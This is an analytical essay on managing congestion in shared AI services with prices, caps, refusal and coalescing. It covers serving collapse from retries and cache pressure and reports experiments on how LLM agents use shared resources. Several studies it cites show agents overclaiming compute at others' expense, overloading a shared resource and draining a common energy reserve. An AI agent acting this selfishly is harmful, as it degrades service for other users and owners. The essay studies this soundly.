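If nobody knows, the platform and the users behave as before. With four users and ε = 0.1, the throttle now destroys 10% of each user's acknowledgements by mistake, while the price is right on average. The throttle still ranks higher. Its errors are positive only half the time, so it never destroys more than half of a compliant user's acknowledgements. Losing half would lower the user's payoff by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while paying the price lowers it by 1.

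If only the platform knows, it can reduce the number of false alarms by raising the four users' targets from 0.25 to about 0.27, but the gain is small.

If everybody knows the maximum estimation error, ε, the platform can do better with a harsh rule that destroys all of a user's acknowledgements when its estimate of that user's sending rate exceeds the target by more than ε. With four users, the target is 0.25 and the cut-off is 0.35. A user who sends at 0.25 loses no acknowledgements, because the estimate cannot exceed 0.35, and the throttle works perfectly again.

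With ε = 0.1 this holds for up to five users. In larger groups the target is so low that users would rather risk some false alarms than stay clear of the cut-off. Under the rule that Canzian and colleagues analyse, each user then sends with probability 0.2, whatever the group size. Ten users fill 27% of the slots, against 39% at the best probability, and fifteen fill 13%, against 38%. The price ranks higher than the throttle with more than 15 users at ε = 0.1, and from about nine users at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 a harsher cut-off does somewhat better in groups of more than nine, so the true crossover is probably a little above 15 users.

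Noise in the platform's estimate of use does more damage under a throttle than under a price, because a user loses traffic when the estimate is too high but gets no bonus when it is too low. With a price proportional to use, overcharges and undercharges cancel out, except when use is so low that the estimate would sometimes fall below zero. Users then pay slightly too much on average.

These crossovers also depend on treating payments as a loss. If the platform returns the revenue, the price does at least as well as the throttle in all three cases and for any number of users, because the platform can always find a price at which everybody sends at 1/n.

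An AI platform counts each account's requests and tokens exactly, so this kind of noise should matter less to it than to a radio manager. The platform is much less certain about tomorrow's demand.

### When the platform does not know demand

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who has to fix either a price or a quantity in advance and can't change it for a while. His main case is a firm whose production costs the regulator doesn't know exactly. In a footnote, he applies the same analysis to the users of a scarce good, with their private benefit in place of the firm's costs.

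For a shared service, three numbers matter:

- b is how fast the value of one more unit of use falls as total use grows;
- d is how fast the congestion damage from one more unit rises;
- σ² is the variance of the platform's error about the value of one more unit.

The expected advantage of the best price over the best cap is approximately

Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²).

In Weitzman's notation this is σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″), with C″ = b and B″ = −d. A price is better than a cap if b is larger than d, and worse if b is smaller. If σ² is zero, the platform knows demand exactly, so the choice makes no difference.

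Suppose agents value one more unit of use at 12 − q + u, where q is total use and u is either 2 or −2 with equal probability. The platform has to set a price or a cap before it learns u. One more unit does damage of 4 when q is 8, and this damage rises by d for each additional unit of use. The best price is 4 and the best cap is 8.

| | Damage rises slowly (d = 0.25) | Damage rises steeply (d = 4) |
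|---|---|---|
| Ideal use if demand is low or high | 6.4 or 9.6 | 7.6 or 8.4 |
| Use with a price of 4 | 6 or 10 | 6 or 10 |
| Use with a cap of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Advantage of the price | +1.5 | −6 |

Under the price, use varies between 6 and 10. That range is close to ideal when damage rises slowly, but much too wide when damage rises steeply.

The delay that each extra job causes others rises steeply as a service gets busier. If customers in a queue like Naor's can't see its length and all join, the average time in the system is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the service rate and λ is the arrival rate. One more job then adds λ/(μ − λ)² to everyone else's total waiting. For jobs that average one minute, that is 2 minutes when the server is busy 50% of the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and 380 minutes at 95%.

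Language models add another source of damage. According to *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026), each request takes up more of the processor's memory with every token it generates. When the memory is full, the system has to evict unfinished requests and restart them later, which wastes the work already done. In the paper's mathematical model, a saturated server that handles similar requests can lose almost half its throughput this way. The paper's simulations show backlogs building up even when demand is below the server's nominal capacity. The paper proposes capping how many requests such a server admits at each step.

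Weitzman's rule favours a cap when a service is near capacity and a price when it has plenty of spare capacity. The case for a cap is even stronger if damage tends to be worst when demand is highest, for example because some servers fail and agents retry.

Prices are dangerous when b is close to zero, because a tiny error in the price then causes a huge swing in use. In the formula, Δ falls without limit as b approaches zero. The radio users whose payoffs rise in proportion to throughput are the extreme case. Agents may come close to it if their owners have many tasks that are all worth about the same.

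So far the cap has applied to the whole group. If the platform gives each of n similar users a separate cap, as rate limits do, the price is better when

b > d × (r + (1 − r)/n),

where r is the correlation between the users' demands. When demands are independent, one user's peak tends to coincide with another's lull, so total use stays fairly steady under a price, and capacity goes to whoever needs it most at the time. In the example with steep damage, a price then beats separate caps once there are more than four users. But if the correlation is 0.25 or higher, separate caps win however many users there are. Agents that retry after the same outage, or whose owners all start work at nine o'clock, probably have highly correlated demand.

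All of this assumes the platform can't adjust quickly. If it could revise its price or cap continuously and agents responded at once, either would work.

### Combining a cap with a price

A pure price and a pure cap are both special cases of a schedule that depends only on a firm's own output. Weitzman (1978), in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, derives the best such schedule, assuming linear marginal costs and benefits. It is a price plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a quota. If the uncertainties are independent, the weight of the penalty equals the curvature of the benefits, which for a shared service is the slope d of the congestion damage.

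In the example with steep damage, the charge for one more unit would be 4 at the quota of 8 and would rise by 4 for each unit above it. The agents would then use 7.6 units when demand is low and 8.4 when it is high, the ideal amount in each case.

A quota with paid overage is a cruder version that customers can understand more easily. Suppose the first 8 units are free and further units cost 5.6 each. When demand is high, the agents use 8.4, which is ideal, and when demand is low they stop at 8, which is slightly too much. This halves the expected loss that remains under a fixed cap of 8. More steps bring the schedule closer to the ideal. In *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010) find that under particular conditions the best number of steps is infinite, meaning a price that rises steadily with use. But heavy and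 light users then face different marginal prices, so capacity doesn't always go to whoever values it most.

Tradable permits avoid that drawback. When supply is fixed and known, Weitzman's 1974 paper recommends giving users ration tickets they can resell. The number of tickets caps total use, and the resale price determines who gets to use the service.

A platform can also sell tiers of priority in its queue, with shorter waits at higher prices. Hassin and Haviv explain that such tiers can help even if all users are alike. Most later arrivals go ahead of a user in a low tier, so that user delays few others by staying. Its decision to wait or give up is therefore closer to what is best for the group.

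### What a flat price per token misses

A flat price per token ignores the current load, and a price based on the average cost per token would fall as load rises. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that a mid-sized open model on rented H100 processors costs $15.25 per million tokens at one request per second but $0.87 at 25, because the same rent is spread over many more tokens. A platform that based its price on this average would charge most when an extra request delays nobody and least when the machines are full.

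Tokens also differ in how much work they cause. To generate each new token, a model reads the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows that with long texts these memory reads can dominate the cost. Agents build up long texts as they work because every tool result is added to the text the model has to process.

*Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026) ran 96 requests from four simulated customers and measured a 9.2-fold difference in cost per token between a search service and a set of agents. A flat price per token would charge both the same rate. Splitting the shared bill by token count gave one customer with long prompts a share 33 percentage points larger than splitting it by measured computing time. Charging four times as much for output tokens as for input tokens cut this gap to 17.8 points. The experiment used a tiny model on an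 ordinary processor, and the gap on commercial hardware could be quite different.

A price that follows the current load would come closer to the real cost of congestion. But each customer's bill would then depend on what the others do, and an agent might not know the price until it sends its request. Weitzman's 1978 paper rules out such schedules on the grounds that firms may not accept a risk they can't control.

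One way round this is to base the price on typical load. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) does this for an organisation that sends classification jobs to several models on its own servers. Each model has a congestion price, which is the extra waiting cost that one more query imposes on the whole system at average load. The routing program adds this price to the query fee when it decides which model to use and whether to get another answer. In simulations, total cost was 5.8% lower on average, and up to 24.4% lower, than with a program that ignored queueing delays. A single organisation controls all the traffic and uses the price only in its own calculations, so these results do not show how agents with different owners would respond to a bill.

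## Can a shared AI service collapse as a radio channel does?

A surge of requests can stop an AI service almost as completely as constant transmission stops a radio channel, but for a different reason. Simultaneous transmissions destroy packets immediately, while simultaneous requests to a server at first cause only delay. Useful work stops only if the delay makes the server spend its capacity on results that nobody receives.

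| | Radio channel | Shared AI service |
|---|---|---|
| What users share | Time slots | Processor time and memory |
| What happens when two users arrive together | Both packets fail | The requests run side by side, or one waits |
| What overuse destroys | Every packet in the slot | Nothing at first, then work for clients who have given up |
| What the manager can do about a heavy user | Jam, which uses up the slot | Refuse the request before any work starts |

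A service collapses only if overload wastes capacity. Waiting alone does not cause collapse. A server that receives twice as many requests as it can handle still runs at full speed. In Naor's queue, the server finished more jobs without the toll, although customers waited longer.

### Answers that arrive too late

Timeouts are one source of waste. A client that has waited too long closes its connection and resends the request. If the server is still working on the first copy, it does the same work twice.

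*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether such retries can keep a server overloaded after the original cause has gone. Zhang and Wang ran vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, on a single H100 processor. They took most of their measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and repeated the main tests on two other models. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens and answers about 400. The simulated clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, waiting a random 0.25 to 3 seconds before each retry.

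Zhang and Wang measured the server's capacity by turning off retries and raising the load in steps until a queue built up. When 3.388 calls arrived per second, the queue grew by 0.605 per second, so the server was handling the difference, 2.78 calls per second.

Each run began with two minutes of load at 0.6 times this capacity, followed by a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity and then 12 minutes back at 0.6. The excess load during the surge was 1.7 times capacity, so it left 1.7 × 107, or about 182 seconds of work in the queue. A load of 0.6 leaves 40% of the server free, which should clear that backlog in 182/0.4, or about 455 seconds.

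Without retries, that is roughly what happened. Service returned to normal 480 to 540 seconds after the surge, and clients received answers to 72–75% of the calls they made after it. With retries, service did not recover in the 12 minutes, and no call made after the surge got an answer within 14 minutes of being due.

When every attempt times out, each call sends four requests, so calls arriving at 0.6 times the server's capacity produce a load of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity. The server completed requests at 95–98% of its capacity, but the clients had already stopped waiting for the responses.

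The same load can therefore leave the service either healthy, with one attempt per call, or collapsed, with four. Engineers call a failure that outlasts its cause metastable, and *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses a retry storm like this as its standard example. The collapsed state can sustain itself whenever the load times the number of attempts per call exceeds capacity. With four attempts, this happens at any load above 25% of capacity, and with the eleven that Claude Code may make, at any load above about 9%.

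To start the process, the surge still has to leave a backlog that lasts about as long as clients are willing to wait. A surge at 1.5 times capacity left 54 seconds of work, and all three models recovered. A surge at twice capacity left 107 seconds, and one of the three did not recover. None recovered after the surge at 2.7 times capacity.

Real agents may be less likely to collapse a service than the clients Zhang and Wang simulated. OpenAI's Python library waits up to 600 seconds by default for the next piece of data, so they estimate that clients with that setting would collapse the service only if the backlog reached about ten minutes. Their simulated clients also kept making new calls on schedule, while an agent that needs one answer before its next step makes no new calls while it waits.

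### Cancelling, refusing and attaching

One remedy is for the server to drop a request as soon as its client leaves. When clients did not retry, this raised the answered share of later calls to 89–91%. When they did retry, the share was only 13–15% (28–38% on the other two models), and service did not recover in any run.

The traces suggest why. The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline. The server would start reading the prompt, the client would give up, and the next retry would join the back of the queue. Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens the server processed belonged to requests it later dropped.

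Other controls did restore service, but they differed in how they treated the calls made during the surge.

| Control | Did service recover? | Surge calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None, with retries on | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100% |
| Server refuses requests beyond 100 | Yes | 41% |
| Gateway passes on 100 at a time, newest first | Yes | 93–94% |

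A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of traffic, here 10% of first attempts over the past minute. The gateway, a program that receives requests before they reach the server, refused about 94% of retries and sent each client a wait time. The server could then catch up, but the budget helped hardly any of the surge calls succeed.

Coalescing attaches a retry to the work already under way for the same call, so the client gets the first attempt's answer and the retry adds no load. With coalescing, every call got an answer, although nearly half of the surge calls took longer than 120 seconds. When the server cancelled dropped requests immediately, retries had nothing to attach to and service stayed down. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this.

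The cap of 100 requests, waiting or running, works by keeping the queue short. At 2.8 calls per second, a server with 100 requests finishes a new one after about 36 seconds, well before its client gives up at 120 seconds. Zhang and Wang also tried a cap of 338, which lets the wait reach the full 120 seconds, and only half of those runs recovered. The lower cap did cause failures during the surge, because clients that the server refused retried within seconds and used up their four attempts while it was still full.

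A cap at the gateway did not help when the gateway queued the excess requests and served the oldest first, because the requests then went stale in the gateway's queue instead. Serving the newest first worked because those clients still had time left.

### Collapse without retries

*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found another way for overload to waste capacity. Its experiments replayed 216 recorded agent sessions on a server with two H100 processors. An agent resends its conversation with every call, and 98% of the prompt tokens in these sessions had appeared in the previous call. The server avoids reprocessing the repeated tokens by keeping each session's record in the KV cache.

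When too many sessions are open, their records no longer all fit in memory, and the server has to process old text again. Calls slow down, so sessions stay open longer while new ones keep arriving, and even fewer records fit.

At 3.3 new sessions a minute, the server was using a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts. Doubling the arrivals for ten minutes caused a collapse that continued after the surge ended. The share of prompt text that the server found in the cache fell from 95% to 27%, and useful output over the next hour fell from 138 sessions to 17. When arrivals surged by only a third, the server recovered within twenty minutes.

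To test the cause, Lu and colleagues added a burst of short sessions. In one run, they ended them all when the burst was over, and service recovered within two minutes. When they let the sessions finish by themselves, the backlog was still growing more than an hour later.

A limit on the number of requests in progress can miss this problem, because an agent running a tool has no request in progress, but its record still needs space. Lu and colleagues propose admitting sessions according to how long their text is likely to become. In simulated surges of three to six times the normal rate, a controller built on this idea avoided the problem while turning away at most 2.2% of sessions.

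### Refusal and deterrence

Park and van der Schaar's manager needs a deterrent because it cannot keep anyone off the channel. Even the device that jams one user's acknowledgements acts only after that user has occupied the slot. A gateway, by contrast, can reject a request before the server does any work on it.

How much this helps depends on what a refusal costs. Let r be the cost of refusing a request as a fraction of the cost of serving it, and let L be demand as a multiple of capacity, with L at least 1. If the same machine does both jobs, serving a share s of its capacity and refusing the rest takes s + r(L − s). Setting this equal to 1 gives

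s = (1 − rL)/(1 − r).

Useful work reaches zero when L = 1/r, where L is the load as a multiple of capacity and r is the resources a refusal uses divided by those an answer uses. If a refusal uses 1% of the resources of an answer, the service still does 99% of its normal useful work at 2.4 times capacity and collapses only at 100 times capacity. If a refusal uses half the resources of an answer, the service collapses at twice capacity.

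For language models, r is small. Zhang and Wang's experiment handled 2.78 calls per second, so each call took up about 0.36 seconds of an expensive processor, while passing through their gateway added 3 milliseconds. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of guidance from Google's engineers, points out that this advantage disappears for very light requests, because refusing a simple lookup in memory takes almost as much work as answering it.

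When refusing a request takes few resources, a hard cap can prevent collapse without changing anyone's incentives. The cap of 100 prevented it even though the clients kept the same retry script. A gateway can also keep the server fully busy, whereas many radio users who send at random can fill at most about 37% of slots if they all use the same strategy.

But preventing collapse doesn't ensure that agents get equal shares of the service. Suppose ten agents share a service at capacity, one sends ten times as many requests as each of the others, and the gateway admits requests at random. That agent gets 10/19, or 53%, of the capacity, and the others can regain their share only by sending more requests themselves. Agents therefore still have an incentive to flood the service, even though it keeps working. A separate cap for each account removes that incentive, as long as an owner cannot easily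 open more accounts.

### Managing load without a deterrent

If one owner runs all the agents, no one needs to be deterred from overusing the service, because the owner bears the effects of any congestion. Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind, a gateway for this situation, after running 11 coding agents at once on a single account. Three agents failed with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens. According to the paper, starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

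HiveMind limits how many requests are in progress, tracks the provider's rate limits, and handles retries for all the agents together. Agyemang and colleagues tested it on a server that imitates a provider. In scenarios with ten or more agents, 72–100% of the agents failed without HiveMind and 0–18% failed with it. Central retrying mattered most. 64% of agents failed when HiveMind ran without central retrying, and 82% failed when it only limited simultaneous requests.

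These figures probably overstate the benefit, since the mock agents stopped at the first error they could not recover from, while real coding agents often retry on their own. The results also varied by chance: the full system lost 18% of agents in one test of the 11-agent scenario and none in another. HiveMind coordinates only the agents whose requests pass through it, so it cannot restrain other owners' agents that use the same provider.

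A platform can also do less work for each request. *BELLMAN* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that shortens answers when the service is busy. It predicts the answer's length, reduces that by 5–20%, and adds an instruction to the prompt to write exactly the reduced number of words. On a server with eight H100 processors that summarised technical papers, the controller cut the time to a complete answer by up to a factor of eight. During the congested period the server used about 25% less energy and completed 19% more requests. An AI judge scored the summaries' similarity to the normal ones at a median of 87%, compared with 88% when the controller was inactive.

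This throttle depends on total load, so it gives no individual agent a reason to hold back. Instead, it cuts the load directly. Reddy and colleagues designed it for applications run by the platform itself, and they exclude tasks such as coding, where shortening an answer could break it. An outside agent that needed the missing detail could send another request.

### Where cheap refusal runs out

The main scarce resource may be behind the gateway. Microsoft warns developers that limiting traffic only at the gateway can push the overload deeper into an application. Requests also differ in how much work they require, so an agent with a capped number of requests can put more work into each one.

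Government services have both problems. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or other reputable sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. They started with 2,288 candidate services, used language models to search for evidence, and checked every included case by hand. The method cannot show how common such surges are or how much of the increase AI caused. In 87% of cases the mechanism was easily produced AI-written text, which people mostly submitted themselves, so this is not a study of agents acting alone.

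Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, and a limit on the number of claims does little about claims of that length. Refusal can also take a lot of work, because the law often requires officials to process whatever people submit. In that case, r in the formula is close to 1.

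Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom-of-information requests. But Schmitz and colleagues note that fees and similar obstacles deter poorer and more vulnerable people most, and that many jurisdictions prohibit charging for welfare applications. Most of the people in their cases acted in good faith. A fall in demand is not evidence that a fee worked, because the claimants it deters may be the people the service is for.

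They recommend digital identity checks, which would let an agency limit claims per person. In the longer term, they recommend simpler forms and more capacity. They consider acute collapse unlikely. So far the strain has mainly been backlogs and overworked staff, which is closer to Naor's queue than to a jammed channel.

### Default settings and self-interest

None of the server collapses described here required anyone to act selfishly. The clients retried because their software told them to.

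*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a real example from October 2025. After a database outage, a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had to reconnect to a large fleet of physical servers. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out, and the software queued them again. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". Engineers ended it by throttling incoming work and restarting machines, which cleared the queues. All the software involved belonged to one company, so there was no conflict of interest for a price to correct.

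*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) examined 200 popular Python projects and found 113 retry settings in 23 of them. Of these settings, 31% had no delay before retrying, and only one randomised the delay so that clients would not all retry at once. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in language-model services, describes agents that all retry at the same fixed interval after an outage and so repeatedly exhaust the provider's rate limit.

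Even careful retry settings can lower the share of requests that succeed. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, three of which failed 60% of their requests. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With three retries at growing, randomised intervals, as standard advice recommends, only 41.5% did. A retry budget that tightened as failures increased raised this to 54.9%.

If default settings cause the problem, the software's maintainers can often fix it by changing them. If owners or agents choose their own settings, the fix also has to keep working after they respond to it. The controls in Zhang and Wang's experiment differ greatly in this respect, but the clients in the experiment never adapted, so what follows is reasoning about incentives, not a measured result.

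Under the cap of 100, the agent that retries fastest is most likely to get the next free place. Serving the newest request first rewards an agent for cancelling and resending its request, which also defeats Hassin and Haviv's version of that rule. A retry budget depends on recognising retries, but an agent can present a retry as a new call. In Zhang and Wang's test, OpenAI's Python kit labelled each retry with a count but sent no identifier shared by all attempts at a call, so the gateway would depend on clients to provide one.

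Coalescing gives agents a reason to include the original identifier when they retry. A retry with that identifier keeps the first attempt's progress, while one disguised as a new call goes to the back of the queue. But coalescing removes only duplicate work, so an agent that gains by sending more genuine requests still has a reason to send them.

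## Do AI agents behave like the selfish users in the model?

The users in Park and van der Schaar's model know the rule, work out what each choice would earn them, and pick the best one. AI agents may do none of these things. In most experiments where language-model agents share a scarce resource, they overuse it, but often for different reasons than the users in the model, and a fee or throttle does not address all of those reasons.

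### A race for computing power

An experiment by Huang and colleagues closely resembles the radio channel. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requests between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to 20 or less, each agent gets what it requested. If they add up to a larger number S, each agent gets its request multiplied by (20/S)². An agent's score rises with the computing power it receives.

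If all five agents ask for 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it gets 8 × (20/24)², or about 5.6, and the others drop to about 2.8. Asking for 8 is a dominant strategy because it gets an agent the most computing power whatever the others do, but if all five do it, each gets only 2.

Huang and colleagues told the agents after each round how much they had received, and compared three prompts. One ranked the agent's own task quality above avoiding the throttle, another reversed the order, and the third gave no order. The agents triggered the throttle under all three prompts, most severely when their own quality came first. Some never cut their requests and left others to make room.

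This throttle was too mild to deter overuse. If the server raised 20/S to the sixth power instead of squaring it, an agent that asked for 8 while the others asked for 4 would get only 2.7, so its best choice would be to ask for 4 too. The experiment shows that agents overuse a resource when they gain by it, but it didn't test what they do when a rule removes that gain.

Language models don't always play a dominant strategy, either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested models in the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the flooding game. Every model either cooperated far more than people usually do or did not cooperate at all. The amount of flooding on a platform may therefore depend on which models its customers use.

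Some evidence suggests that models find a dominant strategy more easily than other kinds of equilibrium. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 48 two-player games with randomly generated payoffs. Qwen-72B, when it always chose its most likely answer, solved every game in which both players had a dominant strategy, from the first round. No model came close to solving the twelve games whose only equilibrium required players to randomise. This favours Canzian and colleagues' individual throttle, which makes restraint a best choice whatever the others do, over a collective rule with several equilibria.

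### When staying away pays

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a different kind of crowding. Their experiment is based on economist Brian Arthur's 1994 El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it isn't too full. In each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two. Each agent's prompt includes the number of agents, the capacity, recent attendance and an instruction to maximise its payoff over many rounds. The agents cannot communicate.

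The table gives one agent's payoff when there are four agents and two units.

| Number of other agents that request | Payoff from requesting | Payoff from staying away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |

An agent in this game earns a point for staying away from a crowd, so neither choice is dominant, whereas a user on the radio channel never gains by staying silent.

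With four agents and two units, larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Agents that tossed a fair coin to decide whether to request a unit would have done so in 31%. In the experiment's other settings, agents that requested at random just often enough for average demand to match capacity would have overloaded it in 26% to 30% of rounds.

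The gap between larger and smaller models may not be due to size. The 43 runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how the experimenters added randomness. The paper gives no margins of error for the two figures, and all six models are now old.

The coin toss is a demanding standard because selfish agents would not keep to it. If the other three agents each request half the time, an agent wins 50% of rounds by requesting and 12.5% by staying away, so it does best to request every time. In the equilibrium where all four agents request with the same probability, that probability is about 65%, and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' result is close to that, so selfish play could explain it. The larger models did worse than selfish agents would in this equilibrium.

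The prompt mattered more than model size. In runs with three agents, one unit and only the larger models, Mori and Johnson gave all the agents the same one- or two-sentence personality. Overload ranged from 25% of rounds for cautious agents to 89% for optimists, with 70% for contrarians and 81% for agents told that patterns repeat. At equilibrium, it would be 50%. The payoffs were the same throughout, so most of these agents cannot have been choosing their best response.

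Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents fail because they draw the same conclusions from the same history and so act at the same time. Their measurements only partly support this. In the runs with shared personalities, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists seem to have shared a habit of requesting too often, which was enough to overload the resource even without requesting at the same moments.

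A price could correct such a habit if the agents respond to it. With four agents and two units, a fee of 0.75 per request would lower the equilibrium request rate from 65% to 50% and the overload rate from 57% to 31%.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used similar payoffs with seven agents and a capacity of one to six units. The agents ran on very small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model saw only a list of past attendance figures and predicted the next one. Outside code compared the prediction with the capacity and tossed a weighted coin to decide whether the agent made a request. In some versions, the agents also learned from their results whether to follow their predictions or do the opposite.

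The effect of diversity and learning on overload reversed at about half a unit of capacity per agent. Below that point, agents that decided by independent coin tosses caused the least overload. Above it, a mix of models that learned from experience brought overload close to zero.

With a capacity of one, the most elaborate version overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that tended to follow their predictions won 84% of the time. A request wins only when there is no overload, so most of those wins must have come from staying away. Agents that won this way scored points but received no service, which an owner with work to finish would not count as success. Because outside code made the choices, the study provides little evidence about whether a language model weighs payoffs as the theory assumes.

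### Copies that move together

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents reason alike. In it, eleven agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Some agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Suppose the weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If too many stronger agents do this, they become the crowd. In a large group, that happens when their share of all agents passes

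f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the limit is a quarter. In the experiment, a single stronger agent had a small and uncertain advantage, groups of two or three had none, and a group of six did worse than the weaker agents. The advantage vanished at a share of about 13%, close to the 14% that the formula predicted from the agents' measured behaviour, although the margin of error ran from 7% to 25%. The same reversal occurred in a control where the stronger agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd, so the stronger agents in the experiment may have shared a habit rather than a strategy based on the crowd.

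Copies of one model have difficulty making different choices, even when they would benefit from doing so. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ballestero and colleagues paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself and rewarded the two for making different choices. The copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

One reason is that language models are bad at choosing randomly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested them in matching pennies, a game in which any predictable player loses. Without a randomising tool, the models nearly always made the same choice, even when told to follow set probabilities. With the tool, they followed those probabilities closely, but when left to decide for themselves, some stopped using it as their own prize grew. Similarly, when Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, few choices followed it,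 and the stronger agents' advantage did not return.

This matters for a shared service because agents that act together cause bigger swings in demand. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ten agents each make a request half the time and act independently, between three and seven of them make a request in 89% of rounds. If they reason identically, all ten make a request in half the rounds and none do in the rest, so a service that can handle five requests per round is overloaded half the time and idle the other half.

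A uniform price doesn't solve this. It changes how often the ten agents make requests, but agents with the same payoffs and reasoning still respond to it together. They respond differently only if their owners value the service differently. The platform can instead pick five of the ten agents at random each round, or assign turns. Either method fills the service exactly without requiring the agents to randomise.

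### A reserve that runs dry

Agents may also overuse a resource because they give too little weight to the future. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four simulated households that share an energy reserve. In each run, all four agents used the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours at night and has a daytime surplus of 7.25, so the four households are 11 short in total. They can cover the shortfall from the reserve, which holds up to 60 and starts half full, or switch off some appliances. Like a fish stock, the reserve renews itself fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. The experimenters varied only the speed of renewal.

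The prompt gave each agent the goal of maintaining its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted. It included a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds.

The table gives the reserve's average shortfall below the half-full level, from 0 (never below it) to 1 (always empty). The last two columns show calculated results for self-interested households that give different weights to the future.

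| Demand as a multiple of peak renewal | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Patient households | Impatient households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.582 |

When demand was 1.2 times peak renewal, the agents almost emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Because of this overuse, they had to buy most of their backup electricity in the second half of the run.

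Patient households would have kept the reserve healthy at every level of scarcity, even though each one cared only about itself. They value service in the next round at 95% of service now, while impatient households value it at 90%. For service ten rounds away, the figures are about 60% and 35%. The agents' results resemble those of the impatient households, but this doesn't show how the agents made their decisions, and they may have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve renews itself. The calculations also assume that households follow fixed policies and that the game has no end.

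Reasoning at greater length helped only Gemini, whose shortfall under the worst scarcity fell from 0.455 to 0.102. The results for GPT and Grok did not change significantly.

A charge for each withdrawal could offset impatience by making agents bear part of the future loss immediately, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test one. Their reserve is also more like a shared monthly budget than a busy server, since a server cannot save tonight's unused processor time for tomorrow.

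The experiment builds on GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Most groups in that study failed to preserve the resource.

### Agents that do too little

A shared resource can be wasted in ways other than selfish overuse. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave 4 to 16 researchers an agent each and one overnight token budget to share, which was too small for all their jobs. The agents could message each other and could start, shrink or stop any job, including other researchers' jobs. The study compared the value of the finished work with the best possible result.

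Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best result, while a single Opus 5 agent that served all the researchers achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger teams did worse partly because many of their agents never did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did.

The theory of selfish users does not predict this, and a price on tokens would not fix it. Adding a lead agent to direct the others helped. When the experimenters told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight agents did better than the single agent. This supports assigning access, at least among people who would accept a common ranking of their work, but agents with rival owners might not accept one.

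### Tests of fees, quotas and sanctions

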